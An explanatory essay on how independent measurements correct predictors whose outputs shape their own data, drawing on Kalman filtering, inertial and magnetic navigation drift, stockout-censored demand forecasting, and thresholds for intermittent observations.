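# Independent measurement as a check on AI predictors that influence what they predict

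## What is independent measurement, and what does it correct?

A navigator out of sight of land can estimate the ship's position by dead reckoning, which starts from the last position established by outside observation (a fix) and advances it using the ship's speed, heading and elapsed time. The errors accumulate. *Dead Reckoning*, a chapter of a US government navigation manual, gives an example in which the fix is accurate to half a nautical mile, and current, wind, compass and helm can together add as much as two miles of error an hour. The navigator draws a circle around the reckoned position, with a radius of 2.5 miles after one hour and 4.5 miles after two, and checks for shoals anywhere inside it. Once the circle is too big to be useful, the only remedy is another fix. The navigator then abandons the reckoned position and restarts the course line from the new fix.

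An online retailer has a comparable problem because it can't observe next month's demand. A predictor (a model that outputs an estimate of a present or future fact about the world) therefore forecasts demand from past sales, and software turns the forecast into an order. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Alibaba. As of October 2025, it set replenishment for every product that Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall platform, covering over a million combinations of product and warehouse. A neural network uses past and forecast demand to set a target stock level, and the system orders that amount minus the stock already on hand or in transit.

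An independent measurement is a reading of the world that the predictor had no part in shaping. A ship's position fix is independent in this sense, because marking the wrong position on the chart does not move the stars or satellites used for the next fix. By contrast, when a retailer's demand forecast is too low, the retailer orders too little and the shelf empties. That week's sales record then shows what the shelf held, which may be much less than customers wanted, so the retailer's next measurement of demand depends partly on its own forecast. Navigation engineers have studied since the 1960s what happens to an estimate with and without fresh measurements, so their theory is the natural place to begin.

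### Predict and update

The central tool of that theory is the Kalman filter, which combines a running estimate with noisy measurements as they arrive. Sutherland and Gelb (1968), in *Application of the Kalman Filter to Aided Inertial Systems*, introduce it with the example of an observer who uses a telescope to watch a drunk near a lamp post. The state, meaning the true condition the observer wants to know, is the drunk's distance to the left or right of the post. Between looks, the drunk takes random steps, so the observer's estimate gets worse. Each look improves the estimate by an amount that depends on how blurred the view is compared with how far the drunk may have wandered.

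When the state is a single number, the whole cycle fits in four lines:

- Prediction: x⁻ = x + u, and P⁻ = P + Q
- Residual: r = z − x⁻
- Gain: K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R)
- Update: x⁺ = x⁻ + K·r, and P⁺ = (1 − K)·P⁻

Here x is the last estimate, P is its reported variance (the average squared error the filter calculates for it), and u is the known movement since then. The process noise Q is the uncertainty the designer assumes about how the state changes. The measurement z has random error with variance R. The residual r is the difference between the measurement and the prediction, and the gain K, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that difference by which the filter adjusts the estimate.

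A ship sails due east from a fix at mile 0, with a reported variance of 0.25 (a typical error of half a mile). It makes 15 knots for an hour, and the designer allows a process noise of 2 for the hour. The prediction is mile 15, with a variance of 0.25 + 2 = 2.25, or a typical error of 1.5 miles. A star sight with an error variance of 0.75 puts the ship at mile 17. The residual is 2 miles and the gain is 2.25 / (2.25 + 0.75) = 0.75, so the new estimate is 15 + 0.75 × 2 = 16.5. Its variance is (1 − 0.75) × 2.25, or about 0.56, a typical error of three quarters of a mile. With a much rougher sight, with a variance of 20.25, the gain would have been 0.1 and the estimate would have moved only to 15.2.

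The gain changes as knowledge accumulates. *Safety Considerations With Kalman Filters*, a US Navy report (Cantone and Chirkis, 2019), applies a one-number filter to a stationary vehicle. The filter starts from a blind guess of 0 feet with a variance of 1,000, and the sensor variance is 0.1. The first gain is therefore 0.9999, so the first reading, 0.9 feet, almost entirely replaces the guess. By the second reading the gain has fallen to about one half. The estimate then settles quickly near the true value, with much less scatter than the readings.

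The measurement z does not appear in the formula for P⁺, the reported variance. That variance follows from Q and R, which are the designer's assumptions, so it shrinks by the same amount whether the residual was two miles or twenty. A small reported error therefore does not prove that the true error is small.

A measurement also corrects less than it appears to. The ship's navigator divides the offset between fix and reckoned position by the hours since the last fix, treats the result as a steady drift, and applies it to the next stretch of reckoning. This drift is effectively a residual, and according to the navigation manual it gives only the combined effect of all the errors, so it cannot separate the effect of a current from that of careless steering. In the lamp-post example, the telescope registers movement only across the line of sight, so no number of looks would correct an error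 about how far away the drunk is. The measurement channel therefore has to mean the whole path from the world to a recorded reading, including the choice of what to measure and the instrument.

### When the predictor steers

A ship's estimated position also affects where it goes. A captain who believes the ship is too far south turns north, so the estimate changes the true position. The theory can account for this because the captain knows what order was given, and the prediction includes that order as u. Sutherland and Gelb treat sloppy execution of the order as one more random disturbance. A retailer or a bank seldom has an equivalent of u, because its forecaster has no formula for how the forecast will change what customers do.

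A predictor steers when decisions based on its output change the thing it predicts, or the data that people will later use to judge it. A prediction informs a decision, the decision changes the world, and the changed world produces new data, on which the next version of the model trains. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) draws this as a cycle, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) reduces it to two alternating steps, in which someone optimises the model and then deployment shifts the data. A model doesn't need a goal to steer, so even a spreadsheet can do it if people use it to order stock.

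In an early worked example, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) analysed an airline that uses past high-fare sales to decide how many seats to hold back for high-fare passengers. If cheap seats are available, some travellers who would have paid the high fare buy a cheap one. High-fare demand then looks weak in the sales record, so the airline holds back fewer seats and offers more cheap ones, and high-fare sales fall again. Revenue falls even though each forecast fits the latest data reasonably well. Cooper and colleagues call this the spiral-down effect.

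A prediction that influences its outcome can become more or less accurate as a result. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an example of each: a video that a platform predicts a visitor will like gets a prominent place and therefore more clicks, while a road that a traffic service predicts will be quiet fills up with drivers who read the prediction. The paper also distinguishes two ways a model's measured error can fall after deployment: learning, where the model comes to fit the world as it is, and steering, where the world changes so that the model fits it better. We can't tell from a low error score which of these happened, or whether the result is good. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) showed that accurate predictions of social events are often undesirable.

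### Three conditions of independence

Ground truth is the actual value of the predicted quantity, as far as anyone can establish it without the predictor. A measurement channel gives access to ground truth only if the predictor doesn't influence the channel, and that influence can enter at three separate points. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) similarly separates feedback loops in automated decisions by whether they affect which people are sampled or what outcomes those people have.

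The predictor must not choose which cases get measured. A shop breaks this condition when it stocks an item according to expected demand, because it doesn't record how many customers would have bought the item on days when the shelf was empty. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (Chen, Jin and Qin, 2026) gives a small example in which demand for an item is either zero or one each day. The item was in stock but unwanted on 20 percent of days, in stock and sold on another 20 percent, and out of stock on the remaining 60 percent. If the manager had stocked at random, demand on the days without stock would resemble demand on the days with it. But managers stock up when they expect a busy day, and the log doesn't record that expectation. If the odds of a buyer on days without stock could be up to eleven times higher or lower than on days with stock, the true share of days without a buyer could be anywhere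 from 25 to 75 percent. Suppose an order costs 0.30, an unsold unit 0.20 and a lost sale 0.80. If 25 percent of days have no buyer, ordering costs 0.35 on average and not ordering costs 0.60. If 75 percent have no buyer, ordering costs 0.45 and not ordering costs 0.20, so the better decision depends on a share that the log can't determine.

A longer log of the same kind would not help, because the example already assumes that its frequencies are exact, but records of a different kind do. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, studied a seller with 50 past sales records, all from days when stock was too low to reveal high demand. They calculated the worst-case regret for a standard statistical method, meaning the largest expected cost above that of the best possible order. Replacing one record with one from a day of deliberately high stock cut this regret by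 about 23.5 percent, and replacing five cut it by about 61 percent. These are calculations, not field trial results, but they strongly suggest that a few records collected to reveal demand are more useful than any number of records capped by earlier orders.

The predictor must also not influence the outcomes being measured. For example, *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes how a bank's prediction about a client's creditworthiness sets the client's interest rate, which changes the client's finances. Even if the bank followed every borrower and recorded every default correctly, the default rate would still be partly a result of the prediction. The influence can be less obvious in retail. Where a warehouse system puts its stock affects the delivery date that shoppers see, and the date affects how likely they are to buy, so *Outbound Modeling for Inventory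 Management* (2025) includes a model to correct demand for this effect. In *Closing the Loop* (2025), one system controls both orders and product recommendations. In tests, it reduced recommendations after surges in demand and increased them in troughs, which made demand smoother but also made it partly a result of the system's own actions.

Last, the predictor must not alter the readings. A capable model might tamper with a record, but alteration more commonly comes from routine data cleaning. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (2025), a dataset of fresh-food sales, comes with a procedure for "recovering" demand that uses observed sales while stock lasts and a model's estimate when it runs out. The dataset marks the stockout hours, so users can tell the two apart. Without those marks, a later forecaster would be scored partly against another model's estimates. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting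 pharmaceutical sales, guards against this by keeping the original status of every entry and the method used to fill it.

Alibaba's system also trains on inferred demand for days when stock ran out, and Xie and colleagues take its success in use as a sign that the inference is sound. Nobody can observe unmet demand, so Alibaba scores the system on the share of days that end in a stockout and on how long stock sits in the warehouse. Neither measure uses the inferred figures, so good scores are some evidence for the inference. But the evidence is weak, because a day counts as one stockout whether two customers or two hundred found the item sold out.

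A channel can meet any two of these conditions and fail the third, so each condition needs its own check. An independent channel can also be inaccurate, as when a thermometer is badly calibrated even though no model can influence its readings.

### The claim under test

The claim is that reasoning can reorganise the information a system already has, but only new observations of the world add information about what has since changed.

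In the one-number filter, the prediction step adds Q to the variance, and only the update reduces it. Sutherland and Gelb also conclude that, for linear systems in general, random disturbances can only add to the error when there are no measurements. The data processing inequality is a similar but broader result from information theory. It states that no calculation on a record can increase the information the record carries about anything outside it.

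The claim still allows for predicting some changes by reasoning, without new measurements. A navigator can use tide tables to allow for the tide without taking a fix, and can also estimate the current from an old fix, which improves the reckoning for hours afterwards. A more capable predictor will get more out of the same record than a weaker one, possibly a great deal more, but it cannot work out the part of the change that the record does not determine. The size of that part varies by subject. The claim also requires only contact, which need not be independent. For example, we can still tell from sales on a sold-out day that demand was at least as large as the stock. But it is hard to work out how much of such data is due to the predictor's own influence.

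Independent measurement can fail too, because instruments break and records get corrupted. So it does not follow that measurement is the last corrective left when better models, second opinions from other models, and human review have failed, although people often make this stronger claim too. It would require measurement to keep working in conditions that defeat every other safeguard. At sea, predictions also correct measurements. For ships that carry paper charts as a backup to an electronic system, the navigation manual recommends dead reckoning as a cross-check on the satellite position. If the receiver shows a jump of ten miles in five minutes, comparing it with the dead reckoning position exposes the error.

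## How fast does error grow when measurement stops?

The circle of uncertainty around a ship's estimated position grows in radius by two miles for every hour without a fix. That rate is conservative because it assumes that each hour's errors are in the same direction. If each hour brought a two-mile error in an unrelated direction, the typical error after four hours would be four miles instead of eight. In other settings, the error levels off or doubles every few minutes. How the error grows depends on whether a small disturbance fades, lasts or grows.

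### Three growth laws

A state with a single number is enough to show all three. Suppose it changes in steps according to

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + w(k)

where w(k) is a random disturbance with mean zero and variance 1, unrelated to the earlier ones. Without measurements, the best estimate of the next state is a times the last estimate, because the disturbances average to zero. The new error is then a times the old error plus w(k). Since the old error and the new disturbance are unrelated, their variances add:

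P(k+1) = a²·P(k) + 1

If the starting fix is perfect, so that P(0) = 0, the variance after n steps is 1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a²ⁿ⁻². In the ship example, a = 1. Sutherland and Gelb give the general version for a state with many components, where a matrix replaces a.

| Variance of the error after | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 steps | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 steps | 4.6 | 10 | 152 |
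| 20 steps | 5.2 | 20 | 13,400 |
| Ceiling | 5.3 | none | none |

With a = 0.9, each step removes a tenth of any departure from the average, and the error variance can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. This limit is also the long-run variance of the state itself, so an estimate can have bounded error and still be little better than the long-run average. After 20 steps, the estimate is close to that point, as it keeps only 12 percent of the departure recorded at the last measurement.

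The variance can fall even without a measurement. An observer who starts from a poor guess with a variance of 20 has a variance of 17.2 one step later, because the decay removes 3.8 and the disturbance adds only 1. This improvement depends on knowing the average. If the average has moved since anyone last checked, the observer won't find out by waiting, and the ceiling of 5.3 no longer applies.

With a = 1, every disturbance stays in the state permanently. The drunk near the lamp post is an example, because a step to the left doesn't make the next step more likely to go right. The typical error grows as the square root of the number of steps, so halving the size of the disturbances quadruples the time an estimate takes to reach a given error.

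With a = 1.25, small differences compound. Early in an epidemic, for example, when each case leads to more than one other, a forecaster who misses ten cases today may be wrong by hundreds a few weeks later. The typical error doubles about every three steps, so halving the disturbances delays the same error by only about three steps. Better modelling helps least in this case. When a is above 1, there is also an exact limit on how many measurements an estimator can miss and still work.

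A short trial may not reveal which law applies. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation*, a course reading for navigation students, notes that a decaying error behaves like a random walk over times much shorter than its memory. After three steps in the table, the variance is 2.5 for a = 0.9, already almost half its ceiling, and 3 for a = 1, where it will grow without limit.

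### From a sensor bias to a position error

These laws assume that each disturbance is unrelated to the last. An instrument that always reads slightly high breaks this assumption, and its errors accumulate much faster. This happens in inertial navigation, the form of dead reckoning that aircraft, submarines and missiles use.

An inertial navigation system starts from a known position, velocity and orientation. Its accelerometers measure acceleration along three axes, and its gyroscopes measure how fast it is turning about each of them. A computer then repeats five steps many times a second:

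1. Add up the gyroscope readings to find the system's orientation.
2. Use the orientation to convert the accelerometer readings into north, east and vertical components.
3. Subtract gravity, which affects the accelerometers even when the vehicle is at rest.
4. Add up the remaining acceleration to get velocity.
5. Add up the velocity to get position.

The system's sensors measure constantly, but they register only changes, not position. Any error in a measured change stays in the running total.

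Suppose an accelerometer has a constant bias b. The velocity error after time t is bt, and the position error is ½bt². A bias of one milli-g (a thousandth of the acceleration of gravity, or about 0.0098 metres per second squared) produces a position error of about 18 metres after 60 seconds and 1,765 metres after 600 seconds.

A gyroscope bias affects position indirectly, by tilting the computed horizontal. If the gyroscope registers a turn of w radians per second that isn't happening, the tilt after t seconds is wt radians. The computer then subtracts gravity in slightly the wrong direction, which leaves a false horizontal acceleration of about gwt. Adding this up over time gives a velocity error of ½gwt², and adding that up gives a position error of gwt³/6. For a bias of one degree per hour, the position error is 1.7 metres after 60 seconds and about 1,710 metres after 600 seconds.

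So ten times the duration multiplies the accelerometer's error by a hundred and the gyroscope's by a thousand. With these two biases, the gyroscope becomes the larger source of error after a little over ten minutes. VectorNav, a maker of inertial sensors, derives both formulas and adds the effect of random noise, which grows as t^1.5 for accelerometers and t^2.5 for gyroscopes.

Engineers can measure a bias beforehand and subtract it, but this removes only part of it. Woodman (2007) explains in *An introduction to inertial navigation* that a gyroscope's bias wanders because of noise in the electronics and shifts with temperature. An accelerometer is harder to calibrate because, if it isn't perfectly level, it picks up some gravity, which looks exactly like a bias. To tell the two apart, engineers need to know its orientation precisely. Even a self-contained system therefore needs an outside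 reference for calibration, in this case a turntable that holds the accelerometer at accurately set angles.

### Why horizontal error turns back and height error does not

Both formulas overstate the horizontal error over longer periods, because the Earth is round. Suppose a false acceleration moves the computed position north of the true one. The computer then uses the direction of "down" for that more northerly point, which differs slightly from the true vertical. As a result, a small part of gravity appears as a computed acceleration to the south, back towards the true position. This restoring acceleration is g/R times the position error, where R is the Earth's radius.

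The error therefore oscillates like a pendulum with a period of 2π√(R/g), or 84.4 minutes. Engineers call this a Schuler oscillation, after Maximilian Schuler, who worked out the period. If the system starts with no other error, an accelerometer bias of one milli-g makes the position error swing between zero and about 12.7 kilometres, peaking after 42 minutes. After an hour the error is about 8 kilometres, whereas ½bt² would give 64.

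The oscillation bounds only part of the error. A gyroscope bias keeps turning the computed vertical, so the position error keeps growing, but on average it grows linearly with time rather than with the cube of time. One degree of arc on the Earth's surface is 60 nautical miles, so a bias of one degree per hour adds about 60 nautical miles of error per hour, leaving aside the slower effect of the Earth's rotation. A bias of a hundredth of a degree per hour adds about 0.6 nautical miles per hour. The latter rate is within the range of 0.1 to 10 nautical miles per hour that SatSleuth, a technical reference site, gives for inertial systems of varying quality.

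This also affects how engineers test for drift. The accelerometer above would appear to drift by 18 kilometres an hour in a test that stopped after 42 minutes, but hardly at all in one that ran for a full cycle. The U.S. Air Force Academy therefore tells students to run drift tests for at least 85 minutes.

Height has no such restoring effect. *Global Positioning Systems, Inertial Navigation, and Integration*, a textbook, attributes this to gravity weakening with altitude. If the computed height is too great, the computer subtracts too little gravity. The remainder looks like upward acceleration, which raises the computed height further, and the next subtraction is too small by even more. The error grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 9.5 minutes, or about 11 percent a minute. This is the same exponential growth as with a = 1.25, but slower. After an hour, a height that started 10 metres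 off, with no error in vertical speed, is off by about 2.8 kilometres. Many systems therefore take height from a barometric altimeter, which measures the air pressure outside.

### How far real systems drift

Woodman tested the Xsens Mtx, a 30-gram motion tracker with the kind of tiny silicon sensors used in small, cheap units. The tracker lay still, so any movement it reported was error. Across 500 runs of 60 seconds each, the computed position ended an average of 153 metres from the start. The vertical part of the drift averaged only 1.8 metres, which suggests an error in the computed tilt, because a small tilt error makes gravity appear as horizontal acceleration and barely changes the vertical. To check, Woodman replaced the gyroscope readings with their true value of zero, and nearly all the drift disappeared. Correcting the accelerometer readings instead made almost no difference.

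Woodman then simulated the tracker, using noise levels measured from a 12-hour recording. The simulated drift grew noticeably more slowly than the real drift. The simulation assumed that the starting biases were known exactly, and an error of about 0.03 degrees per second in one gyroscope would have accounted for the difference. An error forecast based only on a sensor's known noise can therefore be too low, because it leaves out other sources of error.

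The same caution applies to VectorNav's calculated errors for typical sensors of each grade:

| Sensor grade | Gyroscope bias (degrees per hour) | Error after 60 seconds | Error after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | 100 | 400 m | 200 km |
| Industrial | 10 | 40 m | 20 km |
| Tactical | 1 | 5 m | 2 km |
| Navigation | 0.01 | 0.5 m | 100 m |

These figures assume a stationary system with a perfect start. VectorNav warns that in a moving vehicle the bias left after calibration against satellites is typically five to ten times the sensor's rated stability. The company also lists an error of 39,000 kilometres for consumer sensors after an hour. That figure, almost the circumference of the Earth, comes from using the short-time formulas long after the Schuler effect has made them invalid.

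*Belief-Driven Quantum Magnetometer Control for GPS-Denied Navigation* (2026) examines drift in flight using recordings from survey flights near Ottawa in 2020 and 2022. The aircraft carried a navigation-grade system whose position estimate was already wrong by 92 to 2,203 metres at the points where the tests begin.

Muradoğlu, Johnsson and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS*, tested better sensors over longer distances. They work at Q-CTRL, an Australian company that is developing the magnetic system in question. Its inertial sensors were strategic grade, with a gyroscope stability of a thousandth of a degree per hour. The team flew a Cessna near Griffith, Australia, in February 2025, and had driven a rental van over country roads the previous November. They compared inertial navigation alone with inertial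 navigation corrected by magnetic readings, and report distances rather than durations:

| Run | Speed information | Error without magnetic fixes | Error with magnetic fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight, 365 km, at 3,600 feet | airspeed | 19,313 m | 515 m |
| Flight, 580 km, at 16,000–18,000 feet | airspeed | 40,000 m | 2,000 m |
| Flight, 300 km, at 15,000–19,000 feet | airspeed | 40,000 m | 2,000 m |
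| Van, 18 km | none | 1,200 m | 180 m |

An error of 19 kilometres is far more than gyroscopes of this quality should cause. Even the largest starting bias in their specification, a hundredth of a degree per hour, would add only about a kilometre of error per hour. Wind is the more likely cause, since airspeed is measured relative to the air, not the ground. In another run over the same 365 kilometres, the system received its full three-dimensional velocity, and the error was only 319 metres without magnetic fixes and 22 metres with them. The 22 metres is the paper's best result, but an aircraft that had lost satellite navigation would have only airspeed to work from. Currents cause the same problem for the ship's navigator, and more precise gyroscopes would not correct for wind or currents.

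In these trials, the team simulated the loss of satellite signals by leaving them out of the navigation calculation, and recorded them separately as ground truth. Woodman's ground truth was that the device was stationary. Measuring how far an estimate drifts without fixes requires a second channel that still receives them, so a crew that had really lost its satellite signals could not have measured its error.

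Muradoğlu and colleagues had said that magnetic navigation still needed testing over open water because magnetic features are often weaker there. In 2026, the US Defense Innovation Unit and Honeywell Aerospace tested it on an Embraer 170 jet that flew from Puget Sound to southern Alaska and back. According to DefenseScoop, the jet spent four hours and 23 minutes over the ocean. Airforce Technology reports that the flight relied on the magnetic system without GPS, and that the Defense Innovation Unit put the improvement at 89 percent. We can't work out how far off the aircraft was from that percentage alone, since it would cut an error of 10 kilometres to 1.1 kilometres and an error of 1 kilometre to 110 metres.

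### Fixes without satellites

Magnetic navigation works because rocks in the Earth's crust slightly strengthen or weaken the magnetic field. Muradoğlu and colleagues put these variations at 10 to 100 nanotesla over a few kilometres, on top of a main field of 25,000 to 65,000 nanotesla. The system measures the field along its path, subtracts the main field and the vehicle's own magnetism, and matches the remaining pattern to a map. In the van, magnetic noise reached 30,000 nanotesla, while the useful signal varied by about 600 over the trip. The software therefore had to learn the van's magnetic behaviour during the first few kilometres before it could correct anything.

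In the flight trials, the error stays within limits with the magnetometer, while the inertial error keeps growing. The improvement comes from measuring the magnetic field at the aircraft's present position, which the accelerometer and gyroscope records don't include, rather than from better dead reckoning.

The map is also a measurement, made earlier, and crustal magnetism changes so slowly that an old map remains useful. In *Belief-Driven Quantum Magnetometer Control for GPS-Denied Navigation*, the map differed from the measured field by 3.2 nanotesla along the track flown in 2020 and by 3.4 nanotesla along nearly the same track 18 months later. But Muradoğlu and colleagues note that public global maps resolve only about 3 kilometres and cover the oceans poorly, and that some of the surveys behind them predate satellite navigation. If a surveyor recorded the aircraft's position wrongly,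 the mistake can therefore cause an error in a navigator's position fix decades later.

The reading doesn't depend on the estimated position, but the fix can, because the search for a match starts near that position. Muradoğlu and colleagues found that their search could tolerate a starting error of up to 4 kilometres. *Forward-Backward Map Matching for Airborne Magnetic Anomaly Navigation* (2026) explains that several different paths can fit the same readings where the field varies little or repeats itself. A navigator who waits too long for a fix may then choose the wrong path.

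A camera can be used for both dead reckoning and position fixes. Mitchell's *NAVAI Navigation Validated for GNSS-Denied UAS Operations* describes a 2026 test on an uncrewed aircraft flying at 16,000 metres without satellite navigation. The software compares successive video frames to work out how the aircraft has moved. This is dead reckoning, so small errors in each comparison add up. The software also matches the view below to a stored terrain map, which gives an absolute position whose error does not grow with time. Matching needs visible features, so it can fail in cloud or darkness, or over desert or open sea.

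An outside measurement of something other than position can slow the drift but not undo it. When Woodman calculated orientation using the Earth's magnetic field as a compass as well as the gyroscopes, the average drift after 60 seconds fell from 153 metres to 5.2 metres. The position error still grew, because a compass measures which way the device is facing, not where it is.

An assumption can sometimes replace a measurement. Woodman describes NavShoe, which tracks a walker with inertial sensors in a shoe. Each time the foot is on the ground, the software assumes the foot's velocity is zero and removes the velocity error that has built up since the last step. This needs no map or outside signal, but it fails if the walker steps onto an escalator.

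## How often must measurements arrive to keep error bounded?

The height error of an inertial navigation system grows exponentially unless an altimeter corrects it. How many altimeter readings can the system miss before the corrections no longer keep the error bounded?

*Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2004) answers this question for a Kalman filter that receives its measurements over an unreliable wireless link. At each step, a reading arrives with probability λ, independently of earlier steps. The filter predicts at every step but updates only when a reading arrives. The error variance therefore depends on which readings arrive, so the paper studies its expected value, averaged over all possible patterns of arrivals.

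If the system is unstable, meaning that some part of its state grows from step to step, there is a critical arrival rate above which the expected variance stays bounded however poor the starting estimate. At or below that rate, the expected variance grows without limit from at least some starting estimates. The critical rate is at least 1 − 1/α², where α is the largest factor by which any component of the state grows in one step. It equals this lower bound when the state is a single number, or when only one component grows and the readings reveal it.

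### Where the threshold comes from

Censi (2009), in *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*, gives a short derivation for a state with a single growth factor a. Each reading that arrives brings the variance down to some small value W. This value varies a little, but it stays between two fixed limits, so we can treat it as constant. Each missed reading then multiplies the variance by a² and adds the process noise Q. After j misses in a row, the variance is

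a²ʲ·W + Q·(a²ʲ − 1)/(a² − 1)

The chance that the last reading arrived exactly j steps ago is λ(1 − λ)ʲ. The expected variance is the sum, over every possible j, of this chance times the variance. Apart from constants, each term in the sum grows or shrinks like [a²(1 − λ)]ʲ, so the sum is finite only if a²(1 − λ) is less than 1. Rearranging gives

λ > 1 − 1/a²

Each extra missed measurement multiplies the variance by a² and the probability of the gap by 1 − λ, and these effects cancel at the threshold. W and Q affect the size of the expected variance but don't appear in the condition, so a more accurate sensor can't keep the expected variance finite if readings arrive too rarely.

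For a = 1.25, the example Sinopoli and colleagues use, the critical rate is 1 − 1/1.5625 = 0.36. For a random walk, where a = 1, it is zero, so any positive rate keeps the expected variance finite. But if one reading in ten arrives, the gaps between readings still add nine steps' worth of process noise on average.

The growth factor is per step, so the threshold also depends on the time between attempted readings. If the altimeter attempts a reading every minute, the height error grows by about 11 percent between attempts, and more than 19 percent of attempts must succeed. If it attempts one every ten minutes, the error nearly triples between attempts, and more than 88 percent must succeed. Successful readings must therefore arrive about every five minutes on average with the first schedule, but only about every eleven with the second, because random misses produce longer gaps in the first.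 If every attempt succeeded, any fixed interval would keep the error bounded, although the bound might be too large to be useful.

### An infinite average can hide a usable estimate

Sinopoli and colleagues illustrated the threshold by simulating the 1.25 example at two arrival rates. Their text gives the rates as 0.3 and 0.4, on either side of 0.36, and reports that the small increase cut the error about a thousandfold. But the plots are labeled 0.1 and 0.15, and the errors fit those rates better. Errors in the first plot reach hundreds of thousands, which takes about 50 missed readings in a row. A gap that long follows about one reading in 200 at an arrival rate of 0.1, but about one in 50 million at 0.3. Since 0.1 and 0.15 are both below the threshold, the plots are evidence that error depends strongly on the arrival rate, but not that it changes suddenly at 0.36.

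The theory doesn't predict a sudden change in ordinary errors either. In this example, the error variance just after a reading is at most 2.5, the sensor's own variance, because the filter could always adopt the reading as its estimate. We can then bound the typical error at later steps by counting the readings missed since the last one arrived. At an arrival rate of 0.3, the typical error is below about 12 at 96 percent of steps, and at 0.4 it is below about 6 at 95 percent of steps. These bounds differ by a factor of two, although the expected variance is infinite at 0.3 and finite at 0.4.

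Extremely rare gaps in the measurements can make the expected variance infinite. Epstein, Shi and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic performance of state estimation across a lossy network*, show this with a state that doubles every step and an arrival rate of 0.74, just below the critical rate of 0.75. The chance of missing k readings in a row is 0.26ᵏ, and the variance grows at least 4ᵏ times over those k steps, so such a gap adds at least 1.04ᵏ times the starting variance to the expected value. A gap of 100 steps has a probability of about 3 in 10⁵⁹ but adds at least 50 times the starting variance.

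The threshold also depends on squaring the errors. Censi shows that the average absolute error stays bounded as long as λ is above 1 − 1/a, which is 0.5 for the doubling state and 0.2 for a = 1.25. Some other ways of averaging give no critical rate. Kar, Sinopoli and Moura (2009), in another paper titled *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, proved that the error variance settles into a fixed distribution at any arrival rate above zero, provided the readings cover every growing part of the state. Below the critical rate, that distribution has no finite mean. They also object that even a finite mean does not reveal long periods when the variance is too large for the estimate to be usable.

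Epstein and colleagues propose a different measure, the probability that the variance stays below a limit chosen by the user. This suits a navigator, who mainly needs to know how likely the ship is to be outside the circle on the chart. Each arriving reading brings the variance below a known ceiling, so the user can calculate in advance how many consecutive missed readings it would take to pass the limit. In their example, the state grows by a factor of 1.3 per step, the process noise is 0.5, the sensor variance is 1 and the limit is 6.25. The variance passes the limit after two or three consecutive misses, depending on how good the estimate was beforehand.

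If 90 percent of readings arrive, independently of each other, the estimate has a 0.1 to 1 percent chance of being over the limit at any given step. Just above the critical arrival rate for this state, which is about 41 percent, the expected variance is finite, but the estimate is over the limit 21 to 35 percent of the time. Depending on the purpose, a rate below the critical rate can therefore be good enough, and one above it can be far too low.

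Readings often go missing in bursts, for instance when a vehicle drives through a tunnel. *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network* (Shi, Epstein and Murray, 2010) gives formulas for this case as well as for independent misses. If 90 percent of readings still arrive on average, but each miss is followed by another with probability 0.8, the chance of being over the limit rises to between 6.4 and 8 percent. The expected variance becomes infinite, because each further miss multiplies the probability by 0.8 and the variance by 1.69, for a combined factor of about 1.35, which is more than 1. Judging a measurement schedule therefore requires knowing how long the gaps last as well as the average arrival rate.

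### How many bits each step needs

So far, we have assumed that every reading that arrives has unlimited numerical precision. The data-rate theorem covers the opposite case, in which every message arrives but carries a limited number of bits. A controller stabilises a system by steering it so that its state doesn't grow without bound. *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) explains that a controller can do this for a linear system only if it receives more bits per step than the sum of log₂ of the growth factors of the system's unstable components.

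To see why, suppose the controller can locate the state only to within an interval of width 1. One step later, the interval is *a* times as wide. Steering shifts the interval by a known amount but doesn't narrow it. Each bit the controller receives can at best halve the interval. The messages must therefore shrink it by a factor of more than *a* per step on average, which takes more than log₂ *a* bits per step.

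For *a* = 2, the controller needs more than log₂ 2 = 1 bit per step. For *a* = 1.25, it needs more than about 0.32 bits per step. One bit every three steps is enough in that case, because the interval widens over three steps by a factor of 1.25³ ≈ 1.95, slightly less than the factor of 2 by which one bit narrows it. A system with both components would need more than about 1.32 bits per step. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (2021) states the condition for a single component as a number of messages. The sender must have more than *a* different messages available at each step, so two are enough for *a* = 1.25, but *a* = 2 requires three.

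| Growth factor per step | Critical arrival rate, squared error | Critical arrival rate, absolute error | Bits per step must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 17% | 9% | 0.14 |
| 1.25 | 36% | 20% | 0.32 |
| 1.5 | 56% | 33% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 1 |
| 4 | 94% | 75% | 2 |

Minero and colleagues connect the data-rate theorem to the critical arrival rate by letting messages go missing. If each message carries r bits and arrives with probability λ, the condition for a single growing component becomes

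a²·[(1 − λ) + λ/4ʳ] < 1

For a = 1.25, one-bit messages must arrive more than 48 percent of the time, and two-bit messages more than about 38 percent. As the messages get longer, the requirement falls towards 36 percent, the critical rate from before, so adding detail to each message cannot make up for an arrival rate below that.

The minimum number of bits depends on the system, not on the method the sender and controller use. In *Topological Feedback Entropy and Nonlinear Stabilization*, Nair, Evans and colleagues (2004) noticed that researchers kept finding the same minimum under quite different assumptions about the sender and controller. They then defined this minimum using the system alone and extended it to smooth nonlinear systems. Near an equilibrium, the same formula applies, with the growth factors of the system's linear approximation there.

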